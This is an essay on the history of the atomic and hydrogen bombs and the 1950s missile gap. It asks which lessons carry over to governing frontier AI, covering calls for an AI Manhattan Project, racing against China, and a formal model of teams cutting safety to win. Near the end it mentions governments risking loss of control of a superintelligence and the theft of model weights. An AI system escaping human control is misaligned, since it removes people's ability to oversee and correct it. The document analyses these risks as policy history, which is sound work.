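# The Nuclear Arms Race as an Analogy for AI: Oppenheimer, Teller, the Military and the Lessons That Transfer

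## The American bomb programme and the people who ran it, 1939 to 1955

In the nuclear arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union each enlarged and improved its nuclear arsenal from the 1940s onward in response to what it knew or feared about the other's. The race grew out of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme in which the United States, with British help, built the first atomic bombs. Over about fifteen years, a fairly small circle of scientists, officials and officers made or fought over most of the choices that set its course. People who build and govern artificial intelligence now cite those years to support opposite policies.

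In the dates below, a kiloton is the energy released by exploding 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Chemists in Berlin discover that a uranium nucleus can split in two (fission) |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein writes to President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible |
| 1943 | Los Alamos, the laboratory that will design the bomb, opens in New Mexico |
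| 16 July 1945 | Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb: about 21 kilotons |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 31 January 1950 | President Harry Truman announces that work on a hydrogen bomb will go on |
| 1 November 1952 | Mike, the first large fusion explosion, in the Pacific: about 10 megatons |
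| 12 August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb that draws part of its energy from fusion: about 400 kilotons |
| 22 November 1955 | The Soviet Union tests its first true hydrogen bomb |

### Fission, and why the material was the hard part

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, and isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. A uranium atom has 92 protons. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons, and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which has 143.

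Neutrons carry no electric charge, so they can get into a nucleus that would repel a proton. Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who later emigrated to the United States, began firing them at one element after another in 1934 and split uranium without realising it. In 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found that this had produced barium, a much lighter element. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) explains that this mattered because the fragments weighed less than the original nucleus, and by Einstein's equation E = mc² the missing mass must have turned into energy. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated how much energy was released, and Frisch named the process fission.

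A single split nucleus gives off far too little energy to notice. A bomb is conceivable because the nucleus also releases neutrons as it splits, usually two, and each of these may split another nucleus in a chain reaction. If every fission sets off two more, the count doubles at each step, and about eighty doublings get from one atom to roughly the number in a kilogram of uranium. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a reaction that could carry it, and kept quiet because he saw the military use (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). A chain reaction yields heat and power if it is held steady, but explodes if it is left to run. It also needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, because in a smaller lump too many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split another nucleus.

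Natural uranium cannot be used for a bomb. Uranium-238 splits only when a fast neutron hits it, and it cannot sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235 can sustain one, and by March 1940 John Dunning at Columbia University and Alfred Nier at the University of Minnesota had shown that slow neutrons split this isotope. But a bomb has to work with fast neutrons, because a slow reaction would heat the metal and blow it apart before much of it had split. It is unclear how early the Americans understood this. Gosling writes that physicists already knew it in 1940, while Ord writes that the American programme overlooked it for two years until the British pointed it out.

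So a bomb-maker had to enrich the uranium, that is, raise the share of uranium-235. Chemical reactions could not separate the two isotopes, so every method had to exploit their small difference in weight. Fehner and Gosling (2012), in *The Manhattan Project*, describe three methods that the Americans used in production. One pushed uranium in the form of a gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass slightly more easily. Another shot charged uranium particles through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. A third, which was added late and only partly enriched the uranium, let the lighter isotope drift towards the heat source in a tall column. These methods required enormous plants, and Ord estimates that isotope separation took up about 60 per cent of the whole project's budget. Some scientists had at first doubted that a bomb was worth pursuing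 because industry on that scale seemed out of reach.

The other route to a bomb used plutonium, an element that hardly exists in nature. When uranium-238 captures a neutron, it decays into neptunium and then into plutonium, so a nuclear reactor can turn the common isotope of uranium into bomb material. The chemist Glenn Seaborg identified the new element at Berkeley in February 1941, and by May he had shown that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely to undergo fission as uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element, ordinary chemistry can separate it from the uranium around it. The uranium route cost about three times as much and produced fewer bombs.

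Plutonium, however, was hard to detonate. With uranium-235, the designers could use a gun, in which an artillery charge fires one piece, too small to explode alone, into another. Together the pieces exceed the critical mass. In plutonium, impurities would start the reaction before the pieces had come fully together, and the bomb would fizzle. The scientists at Los Alamos therefore turned to implosion, a method hardly anyone had experience with. Ordinary explosives arranged around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides at once until it goes critical.

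### The Manhattan Project

Szilard and two fellow Hungarian refugees, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, feared that German physicists would build a bomb first and that Hitler would use it. Szilard helped Einstein draft the August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. The economist Alexander Sachs, a friend of Roosevelt's, didn't take it to the White House until October. After two meetings, the president set up a committee to study uranium.

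Little came of it at first. Ord puts American spending at about $15 million over the first three years and $1.8 billion over the last three. A visit from Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, helped change that. He came to ask why nobody had responded to a British report on the bomb, and found that the committee's head had filed it away and the scientists had not read it. Oliphant went to Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who had invented the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating charged particles. Lawrence pressed the case in Washington and later developed the electromagnetic method of separating uranium. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was by then a senior administrator of American war science, as deputy to Vannevar Bush at the Office of Scientific Research and Development.

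In 1942 the Army took over the bomb programme and gave it to its Corps of Engineers. Brigadier General Leslie Groves, who commanded the new Manhattan Engineer District, ran it as a large and urgent construction project. He bought land for uranium plants at what became Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and for plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. He paid for several unproven processes at once because nobody could tell him which would work. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium on a racket court under a stand at the University of Chicago's sports field. At its peak the project employed 130,000 people, and by the end of the war it had spent $2.2 billion.

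Groves picked J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, to lead the laboratory that would design the weapon. Teller came to Los Alamos in 1943 as a group leader in theoretical physics, but he was far more interested in a hydrogen bomb than in the atomic one. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he refused to do the implosion calculations after Hans Bethe became head of his division, and the laboratory had to find other people to do them. One was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British contingent and was passing what he learned to the Soviet Union.

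The designers trusted the uranium gun enough to send it into combat untested, but they had doubts about implosion and tested it first. That test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert and used about 13½ pounds of plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb was the uranium gun. Three days later, a plutonium implosion bomb like the one tested at Trinity destroyed much of Nagasaki. Japan surrendered on 14 August 1945.

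### Who was in charge after the war

The first bill on peacetime control would have left much of the power with the military, and many scientists at Oak Ridge and elsewhere fought it. Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the bill that replaced it. Groves thought McMahon's version weak on security, according to *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a short history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge. Congress tightened the bill considerably, removing the section on free exchange of basic science, before Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

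The law created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency led by five full-time commissioners. In 1947 the AEC took over the Army's plants and laboratories, along with the government's monopoly on nuclear work. A Military Liaison Committee represented the armed forces. In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the field, and McMahon chaired it during the hydrogen bomb debate.

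The General Advisory Committee (GAC), nine scientists and engineers who had led major wartime projects, gave the AEC scientific advice. Its members, who included Conant and Fermi, elected Oppenheimer chairman. The physicist Herbert York points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that several of them also sat on other government panels, which gave them, and Oppenheimer most of all, more influence than a list of their posts would suggest.

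Lewis Strauss was one of the first five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). According to the Miller Center's *Lewis Strauss (1958–1959)*, he had started as a travelling salesman in his father's shoe business, become a partner in a New York bank and risen to rear admiral through wartime service in the Navy Department. He left the AEC in 1950 and returned as its chairman from 1953 to 1958. In 1954 the commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, after a hearing at which Teller testified against him. The US energy secretary vacated that decision in 2022.

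Two military bodies come up often in this history. The Joint Chiefs of Staff are the heads of the armed services, who together advise the president and the secretary of defense. The Strategic Air Command was the part of the Air Force that flew the long-range bombers, so it would have delivered most of the bombs in a war with the Soviet Union.

### Fusion and the hydrogen bomb

Fission releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, and fusion releases it by joining very light ones. The usual fusion fuel is deuterium, a form of hydrogen with one neutron. Nuclei repel each other because they are all positively charged, so deuterium nuclei collide hard enough to fuse only at hundreds of millions of degrees. Early in the war Fermi suggested to Teller that a fission bomb might supply the heat.

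*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces the wartime work on the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. By February 1944 the Los Alamos theorists worried that deuterium would lose heat too quickly to ignite. Adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, would lower the ignition temperature, but tritium was extremely hard to produce. The laboratory gave the Super a low priority for the rest of the war, but Teller spent nearly all of the war's last year on it.

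Teller was drawn to the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, because its yield had no upper limit, which later frightened others. In a fission bomb the designer has to keep the material below critical mass until the moment of firing, and that gets harder as the bomb gets bigger. Fusion fuel has no critical mass. Once it burns, more fuel gives a bigger explosion, and early estimates put the fuel at cents per gram, while fission material cost hundreds of dollars per gram. The most powerful fission bomb the United States tested in these years, in November 1952, yielded 500 kilotons. Oppenheimer had told officials in 1945 that a Super might reach 10 to 100 megatons.

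Most of the people involved changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb, some more than once, though Teller supported it throughout. Oppenheimer and Fermi both endorsed it during the war and opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945. By early 1947 Fermi was urging work on it again.

The question became urgent in September 1949, when an Air Force plane flying east of the Kamchatka peninsula collected radioactive air from the first Soviet test. Truman (1949) told the public on 23 September. Teller, Lawrence, Strauss and McMahon began pressing for an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, and the GAC advised against one. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, testified that the weapon would become the main one in the Strategic Air Command's arsenal (Herman Wolk, *Making the H-Bomb*, Air & Space Forces Association, 2009). Truman announced in a brief *Statement by the President on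 the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950) that he had directed the AEC to continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Within days, news broke in London that Fuchs had been a spy.

At that point nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and the Mike test proved it the next year. Mike was an experimental device that weighed 164,000 pounds, much of that refrigeration for its liquid deuterium, and no aircraft could have carried it. Brookings' *The "Mike" test, November 1, 1952* gives the yield as 10.4 megatons and records that the explosion vaporised an entire island and left a crater 1.2 miles wide. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Bravo, which used a solid fuel and reached 15 megatons. Engineers could readily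 adapt its design for aircraft.

The Soviet test of August 1953 is hard to classify. The device burned fusion fuel and, unlike Mike, was a bomb that an aircraft could deliver. But York argued that it was not a superbomb, because it used a comparatively large amount of fission material to ignite a fairly small amount of fusion fuel and could not be scaled up at will. The bomb tested in November 1955 was the real equivalent of the American design. The Russian weapons physicist German Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that an aircraft dropped it and that its makers had cut the yield by about half to reduce the danger to people living in the region. The yield was still in the megaton range. Goncharov dates the test to 22 November, York to the 23rd.

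### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program and carry out long tasks on instructions in ordinary language. Developers train these models by having computers process vast amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve. Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Compute means the specialised chips, and the time on them, needed to train and run a model. Exfiltration means taking weights or designs out of the organisation that holds them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires no access to the stronger model's weights. Companies, rather than government laboratories, build frontier models. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from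 three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading developers have stronger ones that they have not released. The best models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind.

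## What a comparison between the bomb and AI can establish

People who use the history of the bomb to support a policy or a forecast about AI start from a past outcome, name a mechanism as its cause, and claim that the same mechanism is at work now. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons physicists kept building a weapon they knew could wipe out humanity. Some of those reasons sounded much like what AI developers say today. He concluded that if superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every kind of thinking) is possible, someone will very probably build it. In his argument, the outcome is that the physicists went ahead, the mechanism is the set of reasons that moved them, and the claim about the present is that similar reasons move AI developers.

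An argument from the bomb to AI can get the past wrong by crediting an outcome to something that didn't cause it. It can also identify the cause correctly and still fail, because that cause has no counterpart in AI or depended on conditions in the 1940s that AI doesn't share. For example, inspectors could hope to control atomic weapons by watching uranium, because nobody could make a bomb without a great deal of ore and enormous plants. The same approach works for AI only if developers need some input that is just as hard to hide and to do without.

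A lesson passes the transfer test if the mechanism that produced the nuclear outcome is present in AI and the conditions it needed hold there too. General resemblance between the two technologies doesn't settle this. Uranium is a metal and a language model is a set of numbers, and this difference matters a great deal for a lesson about inspection but hardly at all for one about how presidents take advice. A lesson that fails the test today may pass later, since governments can create some of the missing conditions.

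### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that this was the first of 32 recommendations. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat humans across all cognitive domains. The forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* quotes a passage in which the commission asks for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, whereas the name "Manhattan Project" brings to mind a government laboratory.

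Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, took up the phrase in February 2025. WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* reports that he announced the start of "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge and said it was critical that the United States win this race too. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’* gives the reasoning he offered at Los Alamos. He said the wartime project came together in two and a half years and, by producing the weapon before America's enemies could, ended the Second World War and set the country up to win the Cold War. Private industry was involved here too. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) describes a session for more than 1,000 government scientists and OpenAI employees, with OpenAI's president present.

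The White House has since tied its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for research in the national laboratories, to the same precedent. In a column published in Chinese by Caixin (2026), the historian Adam Tooze mentions this and objects that AI, unlike the bomb, came from the private sector.

Others use the comparison more loosely. A paper from OpenAI suggests that the first years of the Cold War may be the closest historical parallel, but only after stressing how uncertain AI's progress and its geopolitical effects are. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, uses "Manhattan Project" to mean large-scale public funding. It proposes that the government pay for training runs that no company would find profitable, to learn what models can do years before those models become economical. That proposal doesn't depend on any claim about who won the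 nuclear race, or why.

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina objected in 2019 to comparing the two. They wrote that people who invoke the project borrow the authority of its success, though it succeeded only under peculiar circumstances. They preferred to compare AI with the electrical grid, which began in private hands, grew piecemeal and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. They did accept one similarity. The wartime scientists built the bomb but had little say in what governments did with it, and Martin and Halina expected AI researchers to end up in the same position.

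Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds one use for the comparison, which is to show how much depends on single individuals in both cases. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions. But a released model does its harm indirectly, when people misuse it, for instance to develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Gibbons quotes two experts who argued in *Foreign Affairs* that releasing such a capability to the public has no nuclear equivalent.

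Even writers who stress the limits of the comparison still use it. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that with AI, as with nuclear weapons, governing the technology at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

### What researchers have used the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation to discuss governing AI. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field. She excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing international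 law to particular uses such as AI weapons.

She sorted the works into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts to control it;
- international security, where researchers borrow from the theory of deterrence and from Cold War strategy;
- international institutions and agreements, where many discuss an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency;
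- safety regulation within a country.

The works on domestic regulation take their nuclear models from the rules for power stations and have little to do with bombs. One proposal would have AI developers demonstrate that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance, a basic principle of nuclear safety regulation. Another work examines whether the law on liability for reactor accidents could work for AI catastrophes. So two people who defend "the nuclear analogy" may mean quite different things. Most of the scholars Hatz read would not call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has uses across the economy, but they think its military uses could produce one.

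Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not closely alike. It gives people a vocabulary, such as the language of deterrence, for saying precisely how the two situations differ, and it provides warnings about what failed. It also widens the range of policies people will discuss, because in the 1940s serious people proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

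This is convincing for vocabulary. It is also fair for policy ideas, as long as nobody treats a precedent as evidence that the idea works, since governments never adopted the plan from the 1940s. Warnings need more support than Hatz allows. One of her examples is the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected it because it would have preserved American dominance. That is a warning about AI only if a rival today would see a similar proposal the same way. Anyone who relies on the warning is therefore making a claim about a mechanism, just as they would be if they recommended copying a success.

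Hatz's selection of works also favours her conclusion, because a critic who saw no lessons in the nuclear case would rarely write a detailed study of it with recommendations for AI.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Critics repeatedly cite a few differences between the bomb and AI, and each matters more for some lessons than for others. The most basic is that AI is a general-purpose technology. In the AI Frontiers article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue that this makes the nuclear analogy a flawed basis for AI policy. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but a country could forgo the hydrogen bomb and keep its power stations. A country that held back frontier AI would lose some medical, scientific and commercial uses along with the weapons.

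Private companies control frontier AI, whereas the American government controlled the bomb programme almost from the start. Officials in the 1940s could decide in secret whether to build a weapon, but a government that wants to stop or redirect an AI model today has to deal with firms that have investors, customers and competitors.

AI models are also software, which is easy to copy. A thief can take a model's weights and leave the owner's copy untouched, so the owner may notice nothing. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, notes that export controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. The chips used to train the models, however, are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review therefore apply the logic of uranium controls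 to chips, though they concede that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect.

Public release, the difference that Gibbons singles out, affects secrecy as well as safety. The United States let no one outside the government use its atomic bombs, whereas millions of people, including rivals, use frontier models every day. Some developers also publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall them after that.

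Finally, AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which showed the world within days what an atomic bomb could do. Experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a comparable event may never come. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, likens the danger to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. If harm from AI builds up through a slow cascade of effects, no single shock will settle opinion, and lessons that depend on the political mood of 1945 will be hard to apply.

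### A single case

The world has gone from the discovery of fission to the hydrogen bomb only once. Hatz repeats two cautions from the works she reviewed. One is that a single case, which the surviving records may distort, supports few general conclusions. The other, from Ord, is that history does not show what would have happened otherwise.

Both problems are worse when several possible causes occur together. The Manhattan Project had secrecy, state control, refugee physicists, a world war and almost unlimited money. Nobody can repeat the project without the secrecy to find out whether the bomb would have come later, or perhaps sooner.

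Comparisons within the period help a little. Germany kept some brilliant physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, but never gave them a budget close to the American one, so talent alone evidently wasn't enough to build a bomb. Minutes, letters and intelligence reports also show what people knew when they made a decision, which rules out some explanations of why they made it. But they can't show how Stalin would have responded to an offer that Truman never made.

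### Worked example: "a secret state crash programme wins"

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He wrote in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that no startup could handle superintelligence and that the endgame would take place inside a secure government facility. His forecast and Wright's speeches both rest on the idea that a country wins through a secret state crash programme.

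The United States won in the sense that it built the first atomic bomb, about three years after the Army took charge, but it had little competition from Germany. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his armaments chief and physicists had estimated that a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The Soviet Union did race after Hiroshima, with its own secret state crash programme, and came second. Secrecy, urgency and state control therefore can't explain who came first, since both countries had them. An earlier start and more money explain it better. Wright's further claim that the bomb set the United States up to win the Cold War depends on a much longer chain of causes, and the American monopoly lasted only four years of that conflict.

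The history supports a more modest claim, that a government can solve an engineering problem very fast when it concentrates money, people and authority on it and pays for several solutions at once. Martin and Halina list what this took in the 1940s: science that was already in place, a clearly defined problem, the leading experts under one command, funds that only a state could supply, and fear of the enemy.

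Some of the objections on that list have weakened. In 2019 Martin and Halina could object that nobody understood the principles of intelligence well enough for a crash programme. Nobody fully understands them now, yet developers have built very capable general models. Martin and Halina also doubted that anyone would spend as much on AI as the Manhattan Project cost, about $30 billion in 2019 money. Technology companies now spend several times that every year on data centres. AI therefore no longer needs a government to fund it on that scale, which removes one of the main reasons the bomb had to be a state project.

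Fear of a rival is present too, at least in Washington, where officials speak of China much as the wartime scientists spoke of Germany.

The other conditions are weaker for AI. The Trinity test showed everyone on the project that the bomb worked. AGI has no such test, and a project manager couldn't use the commission's definition, which covers every cognitive domain, to tell when the job is done. AI experts work for competing companies in several countries. The Manhattan Project also relied on companies. DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford, but the government owned them and the plutonium.

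Secrecy is the weakest of all. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what a national project would require, supports building one but finds that security at the leading developers is far too weak to keep out hostile states. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Los Alamos had far tighter security than any AI company, and Fuchs still leaked the design of the plutonium bomb.

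A defender of the forecast can also cite the risk of theft. The essay *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* treats AI as an input to many products, like electricity, which governments have had no need to take over in secret. One reader replied that if an adversary could steal the weights of an AGI model, guarding them would become a matter of national security, and the government would step in for that reason alone. This is a good argument that a state project may happen, but it gives no reason to think the project would come first or could keep its results to itself.

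The lesson as stated fails the transfer test, mainly because AI lacks a defined target and secrecy would be so hard to keep. The narrower mechanism carries over to the parts of AI that resemble building the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, such as the construction of power stations, chip factories and secure data centres. Engineers know what to build in these cases, and a government with money and legal authority can get it built sooner.

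## Racing because a rival may be racing

Szilard and his friends wanted an American bomb because they feared a German one, and the case for a national AI project usually rests on a similar fear of China. People shorten the reasoning to "if we don't build it, they will", which leaves most of the argument unstated. To justify building something dangerous on these grounds, all of the following have to be true:

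- The rival is trying to build it.
- The rival could succeed first.
- The rival's success would be disastrous.
- Our own programme makes that disaster less likely or less severe.
- Nothing cheaper or safer would do as well.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that people usually argue about whether there is a race and treat the other claims as background. Many also assume that China would race whatever the United States did.

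Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) they illustrate the argument for it with numbers. Suppose the American government thinks it has a 10 per cent risk of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and then either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. A government that cares above all about its own survival, and ranks these outcomes as equally bad, will build. But this calculation leaves out any effect of the American programme on China. If American work prompts China to start, or leaks to it, building no longer removes the Chinese risk and may even raise it.

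### What the Americans knew about Germany

In August 1939 Szilard and Einstein had good reason to suspect that Germany was working on an atomic bomb, but they had no proof. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission. That spring a French team had published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and German physicists could read them. Einstein pointed out in his letter to Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He added that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium.

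The suspicion was correct at the time. Ord writes that Germany held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April 1939 and set up a secret project in the war office immediately afterwards. But in June 1942, Hitler decided against a crash programme, just as the Americans were committing themselves to enormous plants.

The Germans made that decision with a fair idea of what a bomb required. Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, points out that they knew about plutonium, and that German Army Ordnance estimated in 1942 that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, which was about right. They judged that a bomb wasn't worth the risk and expense, and concentrated on reactors. Historians disagree about the exact reasons, but Wellerstein mentions that the scientists were wary of promising too much and that nobody in Germany drove the work forward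 as Groves did in America. Historian Mark Walker (2009) wrote in *The Nazi Nuclear Program* that Germany's leaders "did not really try", although the country had the scientists and resources.

The Germans also weren't spurred on by fear of an Allied bomb. After the war the British held ten German nuclear scientists in a country house and secretly recorded them. When they heard about Hiroshima, several at first refused to believe it. They had thought they were well ahead of everyone else and that the Allies would want to buy their reactor research, according to Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*. As late as February 1945, the FBI reported that Germany had asked a supposed agent in America, whom the FBI controlled, where the Americans were making heavy water, a material used in one type of reactor. By then the Americans were running huge reactors at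 Hanford that used graphite instead.

Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that British intelligence knew in the summer of 1942 that Germany was not building a bomb, and failed to tell the Americans. Its evidence is that heavy water was going to several places in Germany, at least one of them purely academic, which suggested experiments rather than a bomb factory. This seems too confident, because scattered deliveries would also fit the early stage of a serious programme. Roosevelt had also already approved the American effort in October 1941. Preston (2017) describes the intelligence as fragments from many sources, which left the Allies uncertain until shortly before Germany surrendered.

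Groves eventually sent the Alsos mission to look for a German bomb project. It followed the advancing armies through Europe and, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), captured most of the leading German scientists, stores of uranium ore and thousands of documents. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that Weizsäcker had left in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. Later searches found no trace of even the early stages of bomb development.

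The American work went on anyway. One set of papers couldn't rule out a hidden programme elsewhere, but that doubt shrank over the following months and the project didn't slow down. The United States was still at war with Japan, and plants that had cost more than a billion dollars were about to deliver. Nor had anyone specified in advance what finding would halt the work. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos once the German threat had gone. Wellerstein doubts that earlier news would have made much difference. Even if Heisenberg had told the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in 1941 that Germany wasn't building a bomb, he writes, few people would have believed it without proof, and by the time Bohr joined the Allied project, it had too much momentum.

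The claim that an American programme would protect against a German bomb was also weaker than it looked. The Trinity test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Had Germany built a bomb in 1944, the Americans could not have responded with one of their own for months. Allied bombing and sabotage were cheaper and did help, by disrupting the German project's supplies later in the war.

### The missile gap

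An intercontinental ballistic missile can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. The Soviet Union successfully tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In November a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the secret Gaither report, which warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. The Soviet Union would then be able to attack, or threaten to, without fear of retaliation. The United States didn't have a fully successful long-range missile test until November 1958.

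Daniel Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, and read the secret forecasts that summer. He later recalled that the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, with thousands to follow. The Army and Navy disagreed, to little effect. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the higher estimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

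In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg learned that American intelligence had found four Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The United States had about forty, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

Ellsberg concluded that analysts had been wrong about Soviet aims as well as missile numbers. The years from 1959 to 1962 were the only time when a large missile force could have disarmed the United States, and Khrushchev hadn't tried to build one. This rules out the rapid buildup that the Americans thought they were responding to, though it doesn't prove that Khrushchev's intentions were peaceful. He may have been waiting for better missiles, and the Soviet Union did build up its force a few years later.

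American analysts made much the same mistake in both cases: they treated a rival's ability to make the effort they feared as evidence that it was under way. Germany had excellent physicists and the Soviet Union had a working missile, so each could plausibly have made that effort.

### Whether it was reasonable to race

Ellsberg himself drew the parallel, calling the missile gap as unfounded as the earlier fear of a Nazi crash programme. On this view, each sprint mainly brought a dangerous weapon sooner. Without the war and the fear of Hitler, the atomic bomb might have arrived about a decade later, after Stalin's death in 1953, when an agreement to control it might have been easier to reach. Large missile forces might have arrived about five years later than they did. These dates are guesses, and it is even less certain that an agreement would have been easier after Stalin.

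Defenders of the wartime scientists reply that they had to act on what they knew. Heeding a false alarm from Szilard would waste some American money, but ignoring a correct warning could leave Hitler with the only atomic bombs in the world, so even a small probability of a German bomb justified a large effort. Americans also underestimated a rival. Some of their forecasts gave the Soviet Union up to a decade to build its first atomic bomb, but it took four years.

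The reply works well for 1939, partly because the American programme stayed small for three years after the letter, which made it a cheap way to insure against a German bomb. The reply still has some force for 1942, but much less after Strasbourg, because it depends on uncertainty about the German bomb and that uncertainty was going away. It is also weaker for the missile gap, because the immediate danger was to bombers caught on the ground, and the Air Force could reduce that danger by dispersing them and keeping some ready to take off.

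When a technology threatens everyone, racing in response to a false alarm adds to the danger as well as wasting money, so caution can be a reason either to race or to hold back. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because its leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. President Richard Nixon had in fact ended the American programme.

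### A formal model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens to safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and *µ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

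A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means skill matters more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own safety level.

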